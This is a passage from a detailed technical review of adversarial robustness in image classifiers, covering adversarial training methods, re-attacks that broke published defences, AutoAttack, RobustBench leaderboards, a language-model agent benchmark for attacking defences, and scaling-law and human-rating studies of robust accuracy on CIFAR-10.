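MART, an older method that puts more weight on images the network gets wrong, shows the danger of relying on PGD alone to measure robustness. It raised robust accuracy by 1.8 points under PGD but not at all under AutoAttack, and it lowered clean accuracy by five points.

RAAT starts from an experiment on images close to the decision boundary. Wang and colleagues selected the training images whose classification an attack could flip with a tenth of the usual budget, and weakened the attacks on those images during training. Robustness hardly changed, and a suitable weaker attack improved clean accuracy. When they instead weakened the attacks on all the other images, robustness fell substantially. The result is useful because some earlier methods gave borderline images more weight and others gave them less. GAIRAT and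 MAIL, which give them more, score 37.7% and 39.6% under AutoAttack on a closely related network, far below plain PGD training.

RAAT therefore uses weaker attacks on borderline images. It also makes two randomly cropped or otherwise varied copies of each image, attacks both, and blends the attacked copies. A consistency term trains the network to make its prediction on the blend match the same blend of its predictions on the two unattacked copies. Compared with PGD training, the full method improved accuracy by 1.2 points under AutoAttack and 0.8 points on clean images.

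RAAT's accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.22 points higher than that of Cons-AT, which trains the network to treat two attacked copies of an image alike. Results varied by about that much between the three training runs. RAAT looks better when Wang and colleagues build it into ReBAT, a stronger existing method. That combination reached 51.65%, against 50.75% for RPAT, a 2025 method and the best earlier one in their comparison. Even so, averaging the weights over the course of plain PGD training had already given 49.89% on that network.

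A3 weakens the channels of a late layer in the network by factors that depend on the size of their activations. During training, it also makes a copy with the channels amplified. One added loss trains the weakened version to classify attacked images better than the amplified version does. Another keeps the weakened version's scores on clean and attacked images close together.

The gain is 9.5 points under PGD but only 3.0 under AutoAttack. The row with the module switched off uses weights from the same training, so the comparison isolates the effect of the rescaling, which adds 7.1 points under PGD and 0.6 under AutoAttack. Gonçalves and colleagues avoided operations that would block the gradient, but based on these figures, the module still seems to make PGD a weaker attack. Most of the real improvement seems to come from the additional training losses.

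The two baselines also differ by 2.5 points under AutoAttack, although both teams call the method PGD training and use the same type of network. That difference is larger than most improvements in the table, and Wang's plain baseline comes within 0.6 points of A3. Small choices, such as the learning-rate schedule and the checkpoint, can evidently matter as much as a new method.

### From small networks to large ones

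Within the range of network sizes these teams tested, their gains did not shrink as the networks grew. A3 raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.4 points on a WideResNet-34-10, which has about four times as many weights as a ResNet-18. On a WideResNet-28-10, a variant of RAAT was 1.1 points ahead of PGD training but only 0.2 ahead of TRADES. On Tiny ImageNet, the RAAT variant led the best of the older methods by about one point with the larger network.

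These experiments don't show whether the same methods would improve the strongest models. Wang and colleagues trained without additional data, as is conventional in this line of research, and Gonçalves and colleagues also used only the standard datasets. An objective that works by reducing overfitting on 50,000 images may help little when the network trains on millions. Early stopping and greater width have better support. Rice and colleagues saw large losses in robust accuracy on ImageNet without early stopping, and greater width raised the peak throughout their CIFAR-10 experiments. Extra data has the best support on CIFAR-10, where it has improved networks from ResNet-18 up to the model with 70.69% robust accuracy.

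## What stronger attacks did to published robustness claims

The inventors of a defence usually measure its robust accuracy themselves, with attacks they choose and tune. In a re-attack, other researchers attack the published defence, looking for errors within the budget it was supposed to withstand. A successful re-attack is unusually solid evidence, because anyone can check that the altered images stay within the budget and that the model misclassifies them. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing defences, only one set out to re-evaluate earlier ones.

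### How a defence can hide its gradient

Rounding inputs before classification can make a classifier look robust to PGD while making it easier to fool. For example, if a classifier's margin is x − 0.52 and its input is the single value x = 0.58, the nearest error is just over 0.06 away, within an attack budget of 0.1. If a defence first rounds x to the nearest tenth, the classifier receives 0.6 and the margin is 0.08. Small changes to x do not alter the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves from 0.58. But any value below 0.55 rounds to 0.5 or less, where the margin is negative, so the nearest error is now just over 0.03 away.

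An attacker who knows about the rounding can apply it when computing the prediction and ignore it when computing the gradient. The gradient of the margin is then 1, so the attacker lowers x. Two steps of 0.02 bring it to 0.54, which rounds to 0.5 and causes an error. Guessing would also work, since 35% of the values within the budget cause errors.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used the term obfuscated gradients for designs that defeat gradient attacks in this way. They described three causes and a remedy for each:

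- **Shattered gradients.** A step such as rounding, or a numerical instability, makes the gradient zero or wrong. The attack runs the real defence forwards but substitutes a smooth approximation when it computes the gradient. This is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), and the example above uses its simplest form.
- **Random gradients.** If the defence makes random choices each time it classifies an image, a gradient computed for one set of choices may not suit the next. The attack averages the gradient over many random draws, a technique called Expectation over Transformation (EOT).
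- **Vanishing or exploding gradients.** If the defence processes the image through a long loop, backpropagation multiplies so many factors that the gradient shrinks to nothing or becomes enormous. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where the loop leaves every h(z) unchanged, and searches over z without differentiating through the loop.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tested these remedies on the defences at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without offering a proof. There were nine, and seven of them relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within the budgets that the inventors had set. Four of the seven show how large the drops were:

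| Defence | What hid the gradient | Claimed accuracy | After re-attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | Pixel values become strings of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | The same | 80% | 30% |
| Image quilting and similar changes, ImageNet | Random steps with no usable gradient | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | Random choices | 32.8% | 0% |
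| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | A long loop that cleans the image | 46% | 9% |

Like rounding, thermometer encoding usually gives the same output when a pixel changes slightly. With ten levels, for example, a pixel value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding's jumps with continuous ramps when they computed the gradient. Accuracy under attack fell to 30% for the version with adversarial training, compared with the 47% they measured for PGD training alone. The defense's inventors had trained it against an attack that could not find its errors, so the training did not teach it to resist them.

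The inventors of random resizing had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used EOT to carry out essentially that attack. Accuracy fell to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the model erred ten times out of ten.

Athalye and colleagues only partly broke Defense-GAN, which replaces each MNIST digit with the closest one that an image generator can produce. They found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The actual defence searches for the closest output imperfectly, so it sometimes altered them. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of images. The remaining 55% accuracy is therefore partly due to the imperfect search.

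### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

Researchers began to test their own defences with attacks designed specifically to break them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To see whether these tests were reliable, they attacked thirteen defences from three leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one to substantially below the claimed figure. Every team behind the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, except one that did not reply.

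All thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked failed, but this result does not estimate the failure rate of defences in general. The researchers picked each defence to illustrate a distinct idea and took only one from any group they expected to fail in the same way. However, they chose the defences before attacking them and reported every result, so they did not select them for having failed.

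One of the thirteen defenses, k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA), is designed to make the gradient useless to an attacker. Each layer keeps its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, so the loss has many abrupt jumps that the gradient doesn't predict. The reported accuracy of k-WTA with adversarial training was 50.0% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by estimating the average slope around the image from 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 attack steps. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%, so adding k-WTA to adversarial training had made the model much less robust.

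Another defence tried to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. It added random noise to the input and rejected it if the scores shifted in an unusual way. PGD's examples stood out because the network was abnormally confident about them, while minimum-norm attacks such as Carlini and Wagner's produced examples so close to the boundary that noise changed the prediction. Tramèr and colleagues avoided both problems by choosing an ordinary image x_t from another class and minimising

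‖z(x + δ) − z(x_t)‖²,

where z is the list of scores. The network then treated the altered image much as it treated the ordinary one. The inventors had claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks. The simplest version of this defence detected 17% of the new ones, and none once the attackers also averaged over the noise.

A third defence replaced the usual training loss with the distance between the network's output and a fixed target point for each class. The original evaluation used attacks based on cross-entropy, which is poorly suited to this defence. Tramèr and colleagues instead minimised the distance from the output to the target point of each wrong class, and reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to under 0.5%.

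None of these attacks required new techniques. Tramèr and colleagues found that researchers often tested a new defence with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without adapting the attack to the new defence. This mistake was easier to make with complicated defences, although usually only one or two of their parts mattered. The accuracy of one defence, which combined three networks and four scoring terms, fell below 5% when the attack targeted one of the terms. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

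### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein took nearly the opposite approach in 2020. They wanted a test that anyone could run on any defence without tuning it, and combined four attacks into AutoAttack:

1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss, in one run of 100 steps.
2. APGD with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, in a separate run towards each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
3. FAB, a minimum-norm attack, aimed at the same nine classes.
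4. Square Attack, a random search limited to 5,000 queries to the model.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

In a 100-step run, APGD can halve its step size after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long interval before the first check gives it time to explore the whole allowed set with large steps, and the more frequent checks later help it refine the best point found. At a budget of 8/255, the initial step size is 16/255, enough to move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. If APGD halved the step size at every check through step 93, it would fall to 0.125/255. Ordinary PGD uses one fixed step size for both exploration and refinement, which the user has to choose.

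Targeting specific wrong classes can also make an attack stronger. On one CIFAR-10 network, untargeted APGD with the DLR loss left 49.40% accuracy, while the targeted version left 37.54%.

Square Attack is in the ensemble because the other three all follow gradients, so a defence that hides its gradient could defeat them together. It tries random changes and keeps those that bring the model closer to an error, using only the model's output scores. On four of the networks that Croce and Hein tested, the attacks left these accuracies:

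| Network | Claimed | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, CIFAR-10 | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| PGD training, MNIST | 89.62% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
| k-WTA, CIFAR-10 | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Distance-based loss, CIFAR-10 | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |

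FAB left the k-WTA network's accuracy at 79.28%, the same as its clean accuracy. The cross-entropy attack had almost no effect on the network with the distance-based loss, while two other attacks fooled that network on every image. A researcher who ran only one of the four attacks could have got very different estimates of robustness depending on which one it was.

AutoAttack measured lower accuracy than the developers had reported for 48 of 49 networks with no random component. For the remaining network, its result was within 0.03 points of the reported figure, which the developers had obtained with 180 restarts of PGD. The reduction exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255, 16 changed by less than six points, as one would expect if the original attacks were sound but slightly weak. The other nine lost between 11.5 and 40 points.

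To test defences with random components, Croce and Hein averaged the gradient over 20 draws, dropped the FAB attack, and adapted Square Attack to average its measurements too. Accuracy was lower than reported in all nine tests, and in seven it was lower by more than 10 points.

The k-WTA results show that a fixed test can overestimate robustness. AutoAttack left 18.50% accuracy on one k-WTA network, whereas the tailored attack by Tramèr and colleagues left 0.16% on another. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that RobustBench therefore lists the best known accuracy for each model beside its AutoAttack score.

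### How adversarial training fared

PGD training was one of the two ICLR defences that did not obfuscate their gradients, and Athalye and colleagues could not lower its claimed accuracy. They could not lower that of the other, cascade adversarial training, either, but it had claimed only 16% at half the usual perturbation budget. Two years later, AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by three points, to 44.04%. Gowal and colleagues had already reached 44.05% with MultiTargeted. The most robust networks in Croce and Hein's comparison were nearly all variations on adversarial training, and several defences that had claimed to beat the original network turned out to be much less robust.

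Differently built attacks agree closely, which is good evidence that the true figure for this network is not far below 44%. Surviving attacks is much weaker evidence for a defence that only its own team has tested. The evidence also covers only the threat model tested. Athalye and colleagues noted that training on ℓ∞ examples gives limited protection against changes measured in other ways.

One MNIST network in Croce and Hein's comparison came with a proof that it was robust on 93.32% of test images at a budget of 0.3, so no attack within that budget can lower its accuracy below that figure. Its originally reported accuracy under attack was 96.38%, which AutoAttack lowered to 93.96%. Future attacks can therefore lower it by at most another 0.64 points. Re-attacks alone cannot rule out a much larger drop for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues.

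### Signs of a faulty evaluation

A reader can often spot a weak evaluation without building a new attack. If accuracy keeps falling as the attack takes more steps, the attack has not converged and the reported figure is too high. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking for this by doubling the number of steps. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they found that gradient attacks with steps of 1/255 usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps. Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious of one ensemble defence partly because its original evaluation stopped after 10 steps.

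Black-box attacks should not beat white-box attacks, since an attacker who has the model's weights can always ignore them. When they do, the gradient is probably misleading. In the original paper on thermometer encoding, images built to fool a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. For the same reason, a one-step attack should not beat an iterative one, and random sampling should not find errors where a gradient attack finds none.

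Accuracy should also fall as the budget grows, and eventually reach zero or the level of guessing. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square, so no classifier with ten equally common classes can score above 10%. A paper proposing a defence based on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% at that budget. It cited the falling curve as evidence that the defence's gradients were sound, although accuracy should have fallen to 10% or less.

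The fault came from rounding in their code, which passed each score through a sigmoid function, squeezing it into the range from 0 to 1, and later took logarithms. A computer rounds the sigmoid of a large score to exactly 1, which makes the gradient zero. Tramèr and colleagues removed these steps, switched to a margin loss, and ran the attack five times for each wrong class. Accuracy at a budget of 0.031 dropped from the reported 57% to under 5%.

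These signs can also appear when a defence is sound. Square Attack beat both versions of APGD on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, yet the network kept 88.50% accuracy. As the sign indicated, the gradient attacks had missed some errors, but only a few. The absence of warning signs does not prove that a defence is sound either. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist neither necessary nor sufficient. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected that researchers had begun to treat the five signs listed by Athalye and colleagues as a sufficient test, especially for defences that add random noise to the network, even though the signs miss some cases.

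### Purification with diffusion models

Many newer defences try to remove the attacker's changes before an ordinary network classifies the image, as PixelDefend did. A diffusion model suits this task because it can add noise to the image, which hides small changes, and then remove the noise step by step. The best-known example is DiffPure, whose originally claimed accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack was 70.64%, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). If accurate, that figure would match what adversarial training achieved with millions of generated images.

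A diffusion purifier combines random choices with a long loop, two of the three causes of obfuscated gradients. A thorough attack also takes a lot of computation, because it must compute the full gradient through every denoising step. BPDA takes less, but it relies on the purifier returning nearly the same image it received. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that this roughly holds for blurring and JPEG compression, but that diffusion purifiers noticeably change even clean images. An attack that ignores the purifier when computing gradients therefore works poorly, and its failure is weak evidence that the defence is robust.

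*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which proposes a new purifier, acknowledges that attacks designed for diffusion purifiers have lowered their reported robustness. Its experiments use inputs to AI agents rather than the standard image benchmarks, but they repeat the older finding that simple transformations protect less against attackers who know about them. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about the compression and 8.3% against one who did. The samples were small, but the uncertainty ranges (28.3% to 51.7% and 1.7% to 16.7%) do not overlap.

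Some researchers who design defences still make the mistake that Tramèr and colleagues described. *Keep It Real* (2025), which studies attacks on purifiers based on image compression, criticises one team for testing an improved defence only against the attack that had broken its predecessor. An attack tailored to the improved defence would probably have lowered its accuracy.

### AI agents as attackers

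Re-attacking a defence takes skilled work, so a program that could do it unaided would let researchers check many more defences. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language models could do this. They found 211 varied defence papers with public code, but after a few hours' effort on each, they could get the code to run for only 46, which yielded 51 implementations. The benchmark also includes 24 defences from a self-study course, whose code is short and written to be easy to analyse.

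The agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the usual perturbation budget. Carlini and colleagues counted a defence as broken if its accuracy on the altered images fell below half its accuracy on clean ones. General-purpose coding agents broke none, so the researchers built an agent that works in four stages: run the defence, make it differentiable, attack it with FGSM, and extend that attack to PGD.

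With Anthropic's language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent broke 11 of the 51 research implementations and 13 of the 24 course exercises. With the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it broke 18 of the exercises but fewer of the research implementations (Carlini and colleagues report both six and nine). These models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores do not indicate what current agents can do.

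Most failures came before the attack began. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research implementations into a form that took an image and returned scores, and made 22 of those differentiable. FGSM then worked on 13 and PGD on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that version lacked. When a gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction, the agent never found the remedy. Giving it the paper describing a successful attack on the defence did not noticeably help. An implementation that withstood this agent may have been protected only by its old software.

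## What the leaderboard scores show and whether 100% is possible

By 2020 there were more than 2,000 papers on adversarial robustness, and it was hard to tell which defences worked. Croce and colleagues started RobustBench to test them in the same way. The leaderboard runs AutoAttack on every submitted network with a fixed limit on perturbation size, and a public library holds the weights of the leading networks so that other researchers can attack them too.

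### Which defences may enter

A fixed attack gives reliable scores only for defences it can attack properly. On the project's home page, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, the organisers call adaptive attacks valuable but too slow and too varied to standardise. They argue that a standard test can still be accurate if the leaderboard restricts what may enter. RobustBench therefore asks that a network

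- have gradients that are not zero in general,
- give the same output every time it receives the same image, and
- run no optimisation loop while it classifies.

The first rule excludes defences that round their inputs, the second excludes random resizing and most diffusion purifiers, and the third excludes Defense-GAN, which searches for a generated image that matches the input. Croce and colleagues chose these rules because such designs tend to defeat gradient attacks without making the network more robust. The rules also exclude sound defences that need randomness.

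RobustBench focuses on robustness measured by attack, but it also accepts networks built so that their robustness can be proven. The CIFAR-10 list includes one, a five-layer network with 44.73% clean accuracy. It scores 32.64% under AutoAttack, and its developers proved it robust on 32.24% of test images, so only 0.4% of the images withstood the attack without being proven robust. But 91 of the 98 networks on the list rank above it.

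### The top scores, and what adaptive attacks did to them

RobustBench has tracks for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, and another for common corruptions such as noise and blur, which involve no attacker. The best results on the four attack tracks, from RobustBench as of April 2026 and from *VanillaBench*, are:

| Track | Networks | Highest robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
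| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 87.28% (AutoAttack only) | 95.51% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 42.66% | 75.22% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 62.12% (AutoAttack only) | 78.80% |

*VanillaBench* gives a higher figure for the first track, 75.28%, and credits it to a network that uses MeanSparse, an operator inserted after adversarial training. MeanSparse replaces feature values near their average with the average, which removes small variations an attacker could exploit. It also flattens the network's response near the average, much as rounding does, so the gradient can mislead an attack.

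Adaptive attacks have tested that score, and it did not hold. RobustBench and its CIFAR-100 leaderboard list results for three networks with the operator, attacked by APGD with BPDA to get around the misleading gradient:

| Network before MeanSparse was added | Without MeanSparse | With it, AutoAttack | With it, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
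| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases MeanSparse raised accuracy under AutoAttack by one to two points, but the adaptive attack lowered it by more than that. All these figures are upper bounds, so they don't prove that MeanSparse makes a network less robust, but they leave no evidence that it helps. *VanillaBench* uses only the AutoAttack scores, so it puts a MeanSparse network first on all four tracks. RobustBench ranks networks by the lowest accuracy that any attack has measured, which puts the plain WideResNet-94-16 first on CIFAR-10. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) gives the same ranking. On ImageNet it puts a Swin-L transformer without MeanSparse first, so an adaptive attack has probably lowered the 62.12% in the table as well.

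AutoAttack seems accurate for plain networks, but a gain of a point or two from an added module needs to be checked with an attack designed for that module. On the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ list, 16 of the 98 networks have a best known accuracy below their AutoAttack score. Eleven of these are ordinary adversarially trained networks whose developers also tested them with the MultiTargeted attack, and the difference is never more than 0.13 points. The other five all have something unusual added: two use MeanSparse, one combines a robust and an ordinary network, one contains a block that solves a differential equation, and one is k-WTA. Their scores fell by between 0.4 and 11 points. The network with the differential equation dropped from 71.28% to 64.20% when attackers reused images that fooled the network it was built from, which itself scores 66.56%.

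Wang proposes such a module, which compares an image's features with average features for each class, computed partly from the other images in the same batch. Adding it to the leading CIFAR-10 network raised measured accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4%. Wang acknowledges that the module obscures the gradient, and attacked it through two smoother substitutes and with Square Attack. These precautions are sensible, but the test used only a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images and 40 attack steps instead of 100, and only Wang has attacked the module so far. MeanSparse looked just as convincing until researchers tried other attacks on it.

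Progress on the CIFAR-10 record has slowed. The record stood at 65.87% in late 2020, about 22 points above Mądry and colleagues' network, and has gained less than eight points since. The list contains no network later than 2024, and it is incomplete because researchers have to submit their networks. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports beating the previous ℓ∞ record on ImageNet by 11.4 points after training a very large vision transformer on a web-scale image collection. The earlier record was just under 60%, so this implies about 71%, well above any network in *VanillaBench*.

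### What robust networks lose on unaltered images

Papers on robust training usually compare a network's clean accuracy with that of other robust networks. *VanillaBench* compares it with the accuracy of ordinary networks. For each of RobustBench's 186 networks on these four tracks, it takes the clean accuracy and subtracts the accuracy of an ordinarily trained reference. One reference is the best published result on the dataset. Another is an ordinary network of the same architecture, where one exists:

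| Track | Mean clean accuracy | Best ordinary network | Mean gap to the best | Mean gap, matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 87.49% | 99.50% | −12.01 | −7.59 | −7.92 (41 networks) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 91.79% | 99.50% | −7.71 | −3.50 | −4.04 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 66.61% | 96.08% | −29.47 | −17.47 | −13.96 (10) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 73.12% | 91.00% | −17.88 | −8.52 | −8.52 (30) |

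(Several of the paper's figure captions contradict these tables. One states that no robust CIFAR-10 network exceeds 64% clean accuracy.)

The gap in clean accuracy between a robust network and the best ordinary one overstates how much accuracy robustness takes away, because the best ordinary networks use newer architectures. Comparing networks with the same architecture shrinks the gap by a third to a half. Some weak networks also widen the average gap. For the ten most robust networks on each track, the mean gap is about 6 points on both CIFAR-10 tracks, 13 on ImageNet and 21 on CIFAR-100. The largest gap on CIFAR-10, 54.77 points, is for the five-layer network with the proof of robustness. The smallest on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track, 4.27 points, is for an ensemble of a robust network and an ordinary one, which classifies 95.23% of clean images correctly and 68.06% under AutoAttack.

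The matched figures are less precise than they look. For 94 of the 184 matched networks, nobody had published the accuracy of the same architecture under ordinary training, so *VanillaBench* uses that of a related architecture. The WideResNet-70-16, often used for robust training, is compared with the 95.34% accuracy of the much smaller WideResNet-40-8. The WideResNet-28-10, also far smaller than the 70-16, has a published accuracy of 96.0%. The largest robust networks are therefore compared with a lower accuracy than some smaller ones, which makes their loss of accuracy look smaller. On CIFAR-100, excluding the substitutes reduces the mean gap by 3.5 points but leaves only ten networks.

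Matching the architecture doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training either, although *VanillaBench* presents it that way. Many of the robust networks on the CIFAR lists trained on millions of generated images, while the ordinary networks trained on only the standard 50,000. On ImageNet, the reference accuracies come from an older training recipe even where a better one exists. Both differences make the robust networks look better by comparison, so adversarial training probably reduces accuracy by more than the matched gaps suggest. Only two networks beat their matched reference, each by about 0.4 points.

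### A scaling law for robustness

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues asked whether robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 lags so far behind clean accuracy because the networks are too small and have too little data. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated images, using the TRADES loss and ten-step PGD. They also varied the quality of the images, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a statistical distance between generated and real images that is zero for a perfect generator.

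They then fitted a formula to the test loss. For perfect images it is

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The last is a floor that neither can lower. Worse images raise the floor, to about 0.56 for their best generator, and reduce the 9.89 to about 7.5. Since the loss is hard to interpret, they fitted a straight line to convert it into accuracy under PGD:

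accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L.

They concluded from the formula that earlier teams had trained networks that were too large on too few images. Using the same training computation as the 2023 record, they trained a network less than a third of the size and reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the 2023 record. With more computation, they trained the WideResNet-94-16 that holds the current record. It has 366 million weights and was trained on 500 million images, counting repeats, drawn from 300 million generated images and some real CIFAR-10 photographs.

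For this network, the formula gives a loss of 0.059 from its size, 0.075 from its data and 0.561 from the floor. The total of 0.695 corresponds to an accuracy of 73.6%. The network scored 73.71% under AutoAttack. The formula predicts accuracy under PGD, which is usually about a point higher, so the prediction was close. Doubling both the number of weights and the number of images would take four times the computation and add about 1.5 points.

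With unlimited weights and unlimited perfect images, only the floor of 0.48 remains, which converts to 89.8%. This is the plateau near 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues predict. They estimate that reaching human accuracy, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations even with perfect data. That is close to a billion times what the record network needed, and would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time about 3,000 years.

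The claim that scaling now takes a very large amount of compute has better support than the exact plateau. The plateau assumes a perfect image generator. With the best generator the paper used, the loss floor corresponds to about 84% accuracy. A second version of the formula, which treats image quality differently, has a loss floor of 0.52 for perfect images, or 87% accuracy. Converting loss to accuracy also means extending a straight line from the record network's loss of about 0.70 down to 0.48. The line cannot hold everywhere, because it gives an accuracy of 126% at a loss of zero.

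The floor depends partly on the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a simple power law, with no floor, to the lowest loss reached at each level of computation. For 10²⁵ operations, several thousand times the record network's training, it predicts a loss of 0.50 (88% accuracy), while the two formulas with floors predict 0.61 (about 80%) and 0.63 (about 79%). All three formulas fit the existing networks, so the data do not determine how quickly the gains will run out. None of them applies to a new training method or architecture, which would have its own constants.

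### The people who rated the altered images

A floor could mean that this kind of training has reached its limits, or that some of the altered test images no longer have a right answer. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their record network misclassified under AutoAttack and had three members of their own research team and GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, label the altered copies. Each rater gave every image one of the ten labels and a low or high confidence. The three people then also labelled the original photographs.

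On average, people labelled about 64% of the altered images correctly, compared with 44% for GPT-4. If people would also correctly label all 7,371 altered images that the network got right, their average accuracy over the full test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues note that this is close to the plateau in their scaling law.

An altered image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, meaning they no longer showed a recognisable member of the original class. In 39% of these, the network and most of the raters chose the same wrong class. One altered horse, for example, looks like a dog. The others were too unclear to identify. Removing the 727 images from the test set raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

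It is hard to dispute that some altered images really do change class. Bartoldson and colleagues print examples next to the originals, and every rater did worse on the altered images. They also cite a 2023 study by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, which found that small ℓ2 changes to larger photographs fool people more easily when the changes come from an attack on a robust network. A likely reason is that patterns people cannot see are enough to fool an ordinary network, while fooling a robust one requires changing features that people also use.

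The number of invalid images is much less certain. The three raters were colleagues who knew the dataset and what the study was about, but had no special training. Three people are too few to represent people in general, and someone who expects an image to be unreadable may give up on it sooner. A single confident correct answer makes an image valid, so adding more raters could lower the count of 727 but not raise it.

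The attack caused only some of the raters' mistakes. Bartoldson and colleagues report that accuracy was 25% lower on the altered images than on the originals. If that means percentage points, the raters labelled only about 89% of the original photographs correctly. On that reading, about 3 of the 9.5 points between 90.46% and 100% come from small photographs that were already hard to recognise, and about 6.5 come from the attack. The network also misclassifies 632 of the 10,000 test images without any alteration.

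An invalid copy doesn't necessarily excuse the network's error on that photograph. The raters saw only one altered copy of each photograph, and attacks such as APGD keep raising the loss after the prediction has changed, so a smaller change might have fooled the network while leaving the subject recognisable. A failure is excusable only if every adversarial example within the budget is invalid, and nobody has tried to show this. The 79.49% score is therefore generous to the network. The raters also checked only the network's failures, which favours the network too. If they had also rejected 5% of the images it classified correctly, its score would be 78.6%, so this second bias is small.

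The 90.46% figure comes from people classifying images that AutoAttack built to fool the network. As Bartoldson and colleagues say, it doesn't show how people would perform if someone attacked them directly. An attack on a better network would produce different images, and perhaps more that fool people. So the human figure may match the scaling law's plateau only by coincidence, especially since the plateau shifts by several points depending on the formula.

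### What a ceiling means for the benchmark

Whether 100% is possible depends on how the benchmark scores answers. RobustBench counts an answer as correct if it matches the original photograph's label, whatever the altered image looks like. A perfect score is strictly impossible only if two photographs with different labels can be turned into the same image within the allowed amount of change, since no classifier can give that image both labels. Bartoldson and colleagues do not show such a pair. In principle, if a photograph of a horse were altered so that people saw a dog, a network could still detect traces of the horse that people miss and label it correctly.

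A score of 100% may not be desirable. The budget of 8/255 was meant to be small enough to preserve the correct label, but some photographs can be changed enough within it that people would label them differently. The benchmark then counts a network as correct for disagreeing with people. Training has the same problem, because the attack used to make training examples can also change what an image shows. When Bartoldson and colleagues ran their ten-step training attack on a test photograph of a horse, the result looked like something between a horse and a dog. If a similar image came up in training, the network would be trained to label it a horse.

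If the realistic maximum is about 90%, the record network is about 16 points short of it, compared with 26 points short of 100%. Most of its failures are still real, since 1,902 of the 2,629 images that fooled it were recognisable by the raters' rule. But the invalid images make it harder to compare the leading networks. The top two on the CIFAR-10 list are 0.61 points apart, or 61 images, and the estimated number of invalid images is more than ten times that.

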